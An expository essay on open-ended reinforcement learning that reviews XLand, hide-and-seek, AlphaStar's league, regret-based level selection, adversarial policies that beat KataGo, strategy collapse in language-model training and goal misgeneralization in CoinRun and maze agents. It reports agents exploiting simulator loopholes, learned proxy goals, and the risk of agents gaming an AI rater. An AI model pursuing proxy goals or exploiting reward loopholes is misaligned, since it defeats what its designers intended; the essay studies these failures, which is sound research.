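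These figures describe one long training process that combined variety, adaptive selection, other players and a great deal of computing power, so they can't show which of these mattered. A later DeepMind project changed the variety separately. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the Adaptive Agents Team, describes an agent called AdA, trained in a version of XLand extended with hidden rules. One such rule is that a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they touch and a purple cube appears. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can experiment first and use what it finds later. Its network does not change during a test, so all of the adapting happens in its memory.

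The Adaptive Agents Team trained agents of two network sizes on each of two pools of tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. The larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. At each network size, agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially at the 20th percentile. The larger network benefited more, which the team takes as a sign that big networks are more prone to overfitting a small pool.

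A pool of 200 million tasks could still be too small because it combines two much shorter lists, one of worlds and one of games, and an agent can meet each of the 4,000 worlds repeatedly in different games. The larger pool has 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games, so the comparison does not show which increase helped. It also rests on one training run per condition, because the team had seen little variation between runs.

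The team also compared pools of tasks that were equal in size but different in complexity, for instance with flat or uneven ground. Enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were simple. But the team tested each agent on tasks from its own pool, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent trained on simple tasks would do on complex ones.

### Choosing tasks to suit the agent

In a space as large as XLand, most random tasks teach a beginner nothing. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by screening every proposed task. The agent and a player that acts at random each try the task ten times, and the task enters training only if it passes three checks:

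1. The agent rarely scores high on it, so it isn't too easy.
2. The agent reliably does better than the random player, so it isn't too hard.
3. The random player does badly, so the reward doesn't come by luck.

The cut-offs for these checks also change during training. Several agents train side by side, each with its own cut-offs. When one agent is at least as good as another at every percentile the researchers compare, and better at one or more, a copy of it replaces the other and continues training with slightly altered settings.

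Drawing tasks uniformly from the same space, without the screening, lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. Removing the competition between agents lowered it by about 20%. The full method also rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, which encourages exploration. Early in training, after 16 billion steps, the agent trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of test tasks, while the agent trained without the screening and this extra reward learned nothing useful.

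So a huge variety of tasks did little good without a way to select among them. Screening uses extra computation to simulate trial attempts, which might explain part of the gain. To check this, the Adaptive Agents Team compared uniform sampling with a similar screen and with a version of prioritized level replay, which stores levels and replays those with high estimated regret. All three methods drew on the same pool of tasks. Agents trained with either adaptive method did far better than those trained with uniform sampling, and they learned more per training step and per unit of computation. Replay did better than screening when the agent got many attempts at a task.

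CoinRun agents managed without adaptive selection, but the designers had already built in a range of difficulty. The CoinRun generator picks one of three difficulty settings for each level, and Cobbe and colleagues report that the resulting spread makes a useful curriculum. Adaptive selection seems to matter more as the space of tasks grows and the useful part of it shrinks.

### Opponents that learn

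In hide-and-seek, the supply of new problems comes from the other team. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the reverse. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but six strategies appeared in turn:

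| Strategy | Roughly when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | After 25 million games |
| Seekers push ramps to the forts and jump in | 75 million games later |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 10 million games later |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | After 380 million games in total |
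| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected no further strategies after the locked ramps. Riding a box, which they called box surfing, works because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it is not standing on the ground, and if it has grabbed the box beneath it, the box moves too. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI, where the team worked, wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. Agents also found other loopholes, and some hiders fled the arena, shielding themselves with boxes.

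The agents' methods surprised the researchers. A seeker on a moving box is still trying to see the hiders, which is what it is rewarded for. Hide-and-seek is good evidence that learning opponents can make an agent's tactics hard to foresee, but as far as anyone could tell from watching, the goal in these games is the one the designers specified.

Learning opponents were clearly not enough by themselves to produce the progress. When Baker and colleagues made the arena less random, fewer stages appeared, and sometimes the hiders ended up just running around with a box as a shield. Scale mattered too. The default set-up, which used 64,000 short chunks of play in each training update, needed 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames of play to reach the fourth stage. Runs with 8,000 or 16,000 chunks never reached it. The researchers also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations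 they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes a lot when "situation" meant only where the boxes were, but much less, and seemingly aimlessly, when it covered everything the agents could observe.

That comparison favours competition over curiosity as a source of purposeful behaviour. It doesn't isolate the effect of opponents that learn. Doing so would require a control group that played the same game against a fixed set of opponents.

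To test whether skills learned in hide-and-seek transferred to other tasks, the team designed five tests with the same arena, objects and controls. They replaced the last layer of the hide-and-seek network and trained the network on each test, then compared it with a previously untrained network and one that had been trained to seek novelty, both given the same training. The hide-and-seek network learned faster and achieved better final scores on three tests: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. It did slightly worse than the novelty-trained network at counting objects that had passed behind a wall.

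The remaining test was building a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet their network learned this task slightly more slowly than one trained from scratch and ended up no better at it. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was hard to separate from everything else the network did in hide-and-seek, and OpenAI describes the overall benefit as not drastic. After six rounds of coevolution, the agents were very sophisticated at hide-and-seek and had made modest gains on other tasks.

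In XLand, Stooke and colleagues held hide-and-seek out of training, although agents sometimes had the goal of seeing a player whose goal was something other than hiding. They saved 13 snapshots of the last agent as it trained and had them play hide-and-seek against one another. Later snapshots were better in both roles. The agent had never trained against these snapshots. Its co-players came from a pool that gained one new member per generation of training, so they changed far more slowly than OpenAI's opponents. The agent got better at hide-and-seek by practising many other games. The two projects differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the pattern suggests that training on many games broadens ability more than deep competition in one.

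### How much of it is compute

Bigger networks and longer training improve results even when the tasks stay the same. The Adaptive Agents Team tested core networks with 6 million to 265 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and scores on new tasks rose steadily with size. Every network trained for the same number of steps, but each step takes more computation in a bigger network. When the team compared networks by total computation instead, the largest was not always the best choice.

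Varied training also seems to produce broader ability only when the network has the capacity for it. In Procgen, the simplest network almost completely failed to train on the full range of levels, while wider versions of a deeper network did better both in training and on new levels. In the AdA experiments, a plain recurrent network, which carries forward a running summary of what it has seen, could not adapt to new tasks. Networks that trained on the same tasks but could look back at particular past moments did adapt.

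Computation is a particular problem for experiments that specialise a broadly trained agent. Stooke and colleagues trained their finished XLand agent for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on each of several hand-made tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of a generous upper limit of 900 points. A fresh agent trained for the same 100 million steps scored 9%, and on most of the tasks it never earned any points.

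Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Kinetix*. They generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks, in a format that can represent walking robots, grasping and simple video games, and trained one agent on them. After some further training on a specific task, this agent did much better than one trained from scratch, and it solved some tasks on which standard training failed completely.

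Both results matter in practice, since anyone who already has the general agent can adapt it with little extra training. But they are weak evidence about the effect of variety, because the general agent had already trained for billions of steps and the fresh agent started from scratch. A better control would be an agent trained for equally long on a narrow set of tasks. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments control for the amount of training by giving every agent the same number of steps.

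### Worlds and tasks made by AI models

People wrote the generators for XLand and Procgen, and the agents started with random networks. Luo and colleagues document that by 2026 much of the field had moved to agents built on language models. These agents start with a lot of knowledge from text and images, which makes the effect of varied practice harder to see.

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes one such agent, a version of Google's Gemini language model that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. The agent first imitated recorded play, mostly by people, and then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The team tested it on two games left out of training, using the Viking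 survival game *ASKA* and 50 kinds of task in *Minecraft*.

In *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks from two. SIMA 2 also did clearly better in ASKA. People who had played video games, but never these two, succeeded at their first attempt on roughly 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team warns against reading much into comparisons between people and the agent, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

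Only one of the ten training environments, *Space Engineers*, was added after SIMA 1, so the number of environments probably doesn't explain the newer agent's better results. The underlying model and training data also changed, and reinforcement learning was added. The paper cites Gemini's general knowledge as a reason for the improvement in *Minecraft*, a game that people have written about extensively. Gemini's original training could be called a rich environment, but it consisted of text and images, not tasks that adapt to an agent.

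Practice in games did improve performance in them. Without it, the small Gemini model on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded on 3.2% of automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and a larger Gemini model on 7.0%, even after considerable work on their instructions. The practice also weakened other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on hard science questions. The team regards these losses as modest. Still, an agent can become more general across games while becoming somewhat less able elsewhere, and testing it only on games would not reveal the decline.

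The same project included an experiment closer to open-ended learning. One Gemini model proposes a task based on the current state of a game. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The first Gemini model can also use SIMA 2's performance to choose tasks that exercise its weak skills. Another model, Genie 3, can generate interactive worlds from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks in realistic-looking Genie 3 worlds, although it had trained only in games and research environments.

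The team measured self-improvement in ASKA with the task-setter switched off. The agent practised a fixed list of human-written tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, and its average attempt eventually scored above 50 across the list. On some tasks it matched or beat recordings of human players. This is evidence that an agent can learn a new game from an AI model's ratings, without human demonstrations of that game. It isn't evidence that inventing new tasks helps, because the list of tasks was fixed. The team had tuned the rating instructions to agree with human preferences, but the reported scores come from the same kind of rating that the agent trained on, so behaviour that earned high ratings without accomplishing the task would have looked like progress.

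### How new the new tasks are

In CoinRun and Procgen, the same program makes the training and test levels. AdA's 1,000 test tasks come from the same distribution as its training tasks, and Stooke and colleagues produced most of their 11,746 test tasks in much the same way as their training tasks. An agent that succeeds on such tests has learned what the generator's levels have in common. This is a real achievement, since agents trained on too few levels don't manage it, but it is a limited kind of generality.

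Tasks designed by hand are a harder test. Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 of them, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, and the final agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, which the training generator could not produce. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it.

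The agent failed some tasks in which the target was on the far side of a chasm, because it fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no inescapable pits, so falling had never set it back much. It also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row. In another task, it had to get another player onto a particular floor. That player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never experimented with the other player's behaviour, so it never discovered this. After half an hour of practice on an easy version of the task, it succeeded consistently.

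AdA shows a similar pattern. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did, although the humans complained of lag. AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object to push another, which rarely comes up in XLand. These agents learned to cope with whatever the generator varied, but they also learned to rely on whatever it kept the same.

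These experiments are evidence of general ability, mostly within a family of related tasks, but they provide very little evidence about whether the agent's goal is general. In an XLand experiment that comes closer to this question, Stooke and colleagues replaced the agent's goal with another partway through an attempt, and repeated this on 500 simple tasks. The agent did almost as well on the second goal as if it had started afresh, although its goal had never changed during an attempt in training. The agent could therefore switch goals, but both goals came from the list of relations it had trained on, and the test did not put the stated goal in conflict with something that had usually accompanied it.

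The CoinRun scores also don't show which goal the agent learned. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent that had learned to run right and dodge obstacles would have solved 98% of new levels just as well as one that had learned to get the coin.

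## Where coevolving training stalls or narrows

Hide-and-seek was a productive arms race because each team's new strategy gave the other team something harder to learn. Many arms races are less productive. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) reviews earlier experiments with competing populations and finds no evidence that they produced long-term global progress, meaning progress against opponents in general and not just the current ones. Some of these failures are easy to miss because the agent keeps winning.

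### Beating only the last champion

Suppose self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts with a policy that always plays rock. Training finds the policy that does best against the current champion, and that policy becomes the next champion. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

| Champion | Against the previous champion | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
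| 1: rock | – | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: paper | Wins | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3: scissors | Wins | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: rock | Wins | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Coevolving training can cycle, as in a game of rock-paper-scissors where each new champion beats the last. If the first champion plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each champion averages a score of 0 against the whole field and always loses to one opponent. Cycling also involves forgetting. The second champion could beat rock, but the third can't, because by then no opponent in training plays rock.

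Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, note that self-play assumes a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds when a single rating per player predicts who wins. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a part that follows such ratings and a part that is purely cyclic. Most games have both parts, so self-play can improve a policy in some respects while cycling through strategies without progress in others.

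Now suppose training keeps every past champion and looks for the best reply to all of them, weighted equally. After rock and paper, another paper would score 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third champion is paper again. Scissors becomes the best reply only when the archive holds more than twice as many papers as rocks. Over time the archive approaches equal shares of all three moves. At equal shares, a player who draws moves at random from the archive breaks even on average against every opponent, whereas each champion in the table had an opponent it always lost to. Only the archive as a whole improves this way, because the newest champion still plays a single move.

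Researchers call this fictitious self-play. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) traces the idea of an archive to a 1997 "hall of fame" of past competitors. The idea is still in use. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league of strong opponents, deliberately weak hand-written ones, and frozen copies of its past self.

### Opponents that teach nothing

If the cat catches the mouse within three steps whatever the mouse does, every tactic earns the mouse the same return and training has nothing to reinforce. The cat learns nothing either, because it already wins every time. Researchers call this disengagement. A common formula for ratings shows how fast the lesson fades. It gives the chance of winning as

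$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in rating and $\alpha$ is a constant. A small improvement in the agent's rating raises its chance of winning by $\alpha P(1-P)$ per point. That is $0.25\alpha$ in an even match and about $0.01\alpha$ when the agent already wins 99% of the time, so the learning signal is 25 times weaker.

Self-play avoids this problem by matching the agent with its equal. When competitors have different roles, as a cat and a mouse do, their environment may favour one of them, which according to *Substitution of the Fittest* makes disengagement more likely. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes one attempted remedy, which rewarded competitors whose opponents got widely varying scores against them. It failed because those competitors usually posed little challenge.

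The same paper describes a "mediocre stable state", in which both populations keep returning to a few solutions. They still seem to compete, but neither explores anything new. Two sides can settle into a similarly narrow convention in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. Its opponent is a copy with the same habit, so the agent may never face a good air attack.

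### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues built AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, to deal with these problems. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the project, playing against a mixture of all past versions had not been enough to produce strong agents. One reason is that many of those games are wasted on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar's league therefore chooses past opponents in proportion to

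$$f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. With $p=1$ and three past opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would meet them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of these games.

The league also contains agents whose job is to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents for 44 days, four for each of the game's three races:

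- **One main agent** has to beat everyone. It plays 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the formula. The remaining 15% go to old main agents it can no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- **One main exploiter** looks for flaws in the main agents. When it beats all three of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts afresh from a policy that imitates human players.
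- **Two league exploiters** look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

In smaller test runs, with one map and one race, the researchers measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. This averaged 46% with plain self-play and between 69% and 71% when past opponents were mixed in. But plain self-play was rated 1,519, close to the best mixture's 1,540, so a ranking by strength would hardly have revealed the forgetting. On a measure of how well a league resists exploitation, main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 62%.

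The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but much of the variety in its strategies came from people. Its agents began by imitating human games, and training kept rewarding some of them for following human openings. In test runs, removing all human data lowered the rating from 1,540 to 149. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a smaller, five-agent re-creation of the league kept getting stronger while its range of strategies stayed very limited. A league preserves and tests the strategies its agents find, but the agents may not find many on their own.

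### When the worst levels can't get better

An algorithm that chooses levels can also get stuck, even if it measures regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. A mouse reaches a fork with cheese hidden at one end, and gets 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best possible return is 1 on both versions of the maze, but the mouse can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is choose at random and average 0. Its regret is therefore 1 on each version, and more training can't lower it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also discuss this "irreducible" regret, which can arise whenever an agent sees only part of a level.

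Suppose ordinary mazes pay at most 0.9, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will end up choosing only the two T-mazes forever. The mouse may be hopeless at ordinary mazes and still have the smallest possible worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

This problem differs from the one Rutherford and colleagues found, where poor estimates of regret send the agent back to levels it has mastered. Their learnability score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, doesn't solve this problem, because a mouse that chooses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the maximum score. But their algorithm fills half of each training batch with random levels by default, so it would still include ordinary mazes if the generator makes them.

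The remedy from Beukman and colleagues is an algorithm called ReMiDi, which works in rounds:

1. Train the agent against a regret-maximizing adversary for a fixed number of steps.
2. Hold the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise on the levels chosen so far. A situation includes everything the agent has seen and done during the attempt.
3. Search for high regret among the remaining levels, leaving out any that the agent can't distinguish from the earlier ones. Train only in situations that those earlier levels could not produce.
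4. Repeat with the levels that remain.

In the example, the agent learns to turn left or right at random in T-mazes in the first round, then trains on ordinary mazes in the second. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if every round reaches equilibrium, regret on the earlier levels stays the same and the worst-case regret on the remaining levels cannot rise. Their practical version trains a single network throughout, so it preserves the earlier behaviour only approximately.

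One experiment compared ReMiDi with prioritized level replay on a task where the agent chooses among 64 levers, one of which is correct. The adversary can show the agent the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the reward or penalty by ten. An agent that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden and 2.0 when it is visible. Prioritized level replay, given the exact regret, trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. Both methods' agents satisfied minimax regret, but when the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly while the other agent still guessed.

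The pattern was similar with simulated robots when the adversary could choose between a walking task and a guessing game. After training, a four-legged robot scored 257 at walking with ReMiDi and −50 with replay. In another test, the adversary could blindfold the agent in a maze. The replay agent trained almost exclusively on blindfolded levels and did worse than the ReMiDi agent, though it still solved many of the test mazes.

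Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Inaccurate regret scores may have hidden the problem by keeping the adversary from settling on the levels with the highest regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations each level can produce, which is easy to compute in a small maze but may be impractical elsewhere.

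### A blind spot in superhuman Go

The Go program KataGo became much stronger than any human through self-play, using more than 15,000 GPU-days of computation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. Each opponent played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained a second opponent, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had used. The second opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. KataGo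 still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The winning opponent loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so a rock-paper-scissors cycle occurs even at the highest level of play. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

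KataGo's developer then began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, winning none of 50 games against a later version, but further training of the attacker brought its win rate back to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence as it developed and tried two others. These are the results for ring attacks retrained against each defence:

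| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More again, with positions from newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

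The nine-round defence is an arms race. In each round the defender trained against the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against, so it had not forgotten them. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move. That attacker won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence did help. The attacks in all nine rounds were variations on the ring that a human player would hardly tell apart, but what the defender learned about one version didn't carry over reliably to the next.

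Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way is unlikely to build a ring that both players misjudge. They infer this by elimination, since they did not train a Go program with a league or any other alternative. Their work is still strong evidence that self-play can leave a serious weakness untested through an enormous number of games. AlphaStar's high rank doesn't rule out similar weaknesses, and Vinyals and colleagues say their games against people did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play.

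### Strategy collapse in language models

Training can also narrow an agent when the tasks stay fixed and there is no opponent. Many language models learn mathematics and programming by attempting each problem several times. A program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) examines why accuracy under this kind of training often rises for a while and then suddenly drops.

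The paper defines a strategy as a group of attempts whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during training. In practice, these groups roughly match different methods of solving a problem, such as algebra or geometry. The paper proves that, under typical training settings, a model that keeps solving some problems but not others will concentrate nearly all its probability on one strategy per problem. It also proves that good accuracy across varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Training eventually pushes the model below that minimum, and accuracy collapses. A fixed penalty for drifting away from the original model can't prevent this if the difference in reward between strategies is large enough.

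The researchers derive a warning signal from a group of $G$ attempts at one problem:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction in which the model's outputs would have to change to make attempt $i$ more likely. The index is about 1 when these directions are unrelated and rises towards $G$ when they are all the same. In the training runs that collapsed, it passed a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

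Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model four suggested methods for each training problem and penalizes it when some methods gain probability faster than others. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best of the usual methods. The suggestions alone brought no improvement, so the balancing seems to be the important part. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems, but Mesh Learning also improved results on other tests and with other models. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, concentrating on one strategy did not have to cause a collapse, because the theory's minimum doesn't apply when there are only four possible answers.

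The result shows that varied tasks don't guarantee varied behaviour. Once a model stops trying a method, training can no longer reward it. These models trained on fixed sets of problems, so the result doesn't count against coevolving training in particular.

### Goals on levels that training never visits

KataGo's blind spot is a failure of skill, since the program still plays to win. None of these experiments measured whether an agent had learned the wrong goal, but training corrects goals the same way it corrects skills, through lost reward on levels where they fail. For example, suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, and an adversary can choose either T-mazes or ordinary mazes with the cheese anywhere. Regret in the T-mazes stays at 1, while the wrong goal causes regret of at most 0.9 in an ordinary maze. Once the adversary has settled on the T-mazes, the mouse never again loses reward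 for ignoring cheese outside the corner.

The levels an adaptive method visits also depend on the state of the agent at the time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that an attack on the final KataGo also worked on a version from a quarter of the way through training, but not on an even earlier one. An attack on that early version did not work well on the later two. An opponent that trains alongside the agent therefore tests the weaknesses the agent has at that point, and another run with the same rules and rewards may test different ones. To tell which wrong goals a run could have corrected, someone would need a record of the levels and opponents the agent actually met, not just a list of every level the generator could produce.

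## How a wrong goal survives varied training

A reward can be correct on every level of a game and still not determine which goal the agent learns. In CoinRun, a platform game with the coin at the far right, the agent earns 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. Suppose three equally skilled agents play it. One heads for the coin, one runs as far right as it can, and one heads for the wall at the end of the level.

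| Level | Goes to the coin | Goes far right | Goes to the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout, coin against the end wall | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New enemies and scenery, coin against the end wall | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along, off the direct path | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| End wall lets the agent through, coin lies beyond it | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Training can weaken a goal only on levels where pursuing that goal reduces reward. As long as the coin stays against the end wall, all three agents would get perfect scores, even on a million new layouts. On a level with the coin on the ledge, two of them get no reward.

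Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this elimination argument. Let $U$ be the goal that training rewards, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $S$ the set of conditions under which the agent trains. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if the same policies are best for both in every one of those conditions:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

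Suppose also that the two goals require very different behaviour somewhere outside $S$, and that training can produce any agent that is optimal within $S$. Then training can produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ outside $S$. The proof shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training algorithms are more likely to produce some of the surviving goals than others. In Brown and Young's mazes, the most salient features of the rewarded object largely determined which goal the agent learned.

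### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this failure in agents built on deep neural networks. They adapted games from Procgen, in which agents trained on random levels learn skills that carry over to new levels. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Their example of the moved coin is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong lesson from its training.

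In CoinRun, the agent learned to reliably reach the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies on the way. An agent that ignores coins will sometimes hit one by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin less often, which suggests that it was not completely indifferent to coins.

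Agents trained with the coin in a random place on just 2% of the levels failed in this way much less often, and larger shares helped more. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. The other 98,000 could not reduce the failure on their own, although they came from the same game and had the same reward.

In the first maze experiments, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. One plausible reason is that running towards the corner still takes an agent most of the way to nearby cheese, so the wrong goal adds only a few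 steps. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin can lose the whole reward.

In a second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line's position varied at random, as did the maze's layout, size and background. The researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal. But the random variation in training had never separated colour from shape, so seeking either one would have earned the same reward.

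The remaining game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test reversed that ratio, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent comes across them more often than it earns a reward.

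### Two wrong goals in one agent

These agents have an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training judges the actor's moves by the critic's estimates, so one might expect both to track the same thing.

Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the places the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, the actor went through and kept moving right.

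The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the reward was for the coin. On the training levels, moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always went together. This is a problem for inferring an agent's goal from its internal estimates, because the critic's estimates would have led to the wrong conclusion about what the agent does.

Researchers can also misdescribe an agent's goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the yellow-line experiment in a simpler maze, where training was fast enough to produce more than 1,000 agents. Most agents again preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggested that they were pursuing colour. But when the line was green, many preferred the line. The agent receives the image as separate grids of red, green and blue values,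 and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. They concluded that agents learn to find the object mainly through one grid, and that which grid is arbitrary. Changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference.

The explanation is incomplete, because with plain black backgrounds an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line. Still, the result suggests that "prefers colour to shape" is a human simplification of something messier.

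### Relevant and irrelevant variety

All of these agents trained on varied levels, but the levels did not vary in the feature that separates the candidate goals. Variety is relevant to a pair of goals if it produces levels on which pursuing them earns different rewards. For "get the coin" and "run right", moving the coin is relevant but new CoinRun layouts are not. Moving the coin does not, however, separate "get the coin" from "get anything round and yellow". A designer would have to add other round yellow objects to do that.

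Irrelevant variety still affects the agent, because it builds skill, as the extra layouts did in the CoinRun experiments by Cobbe and colleagues.

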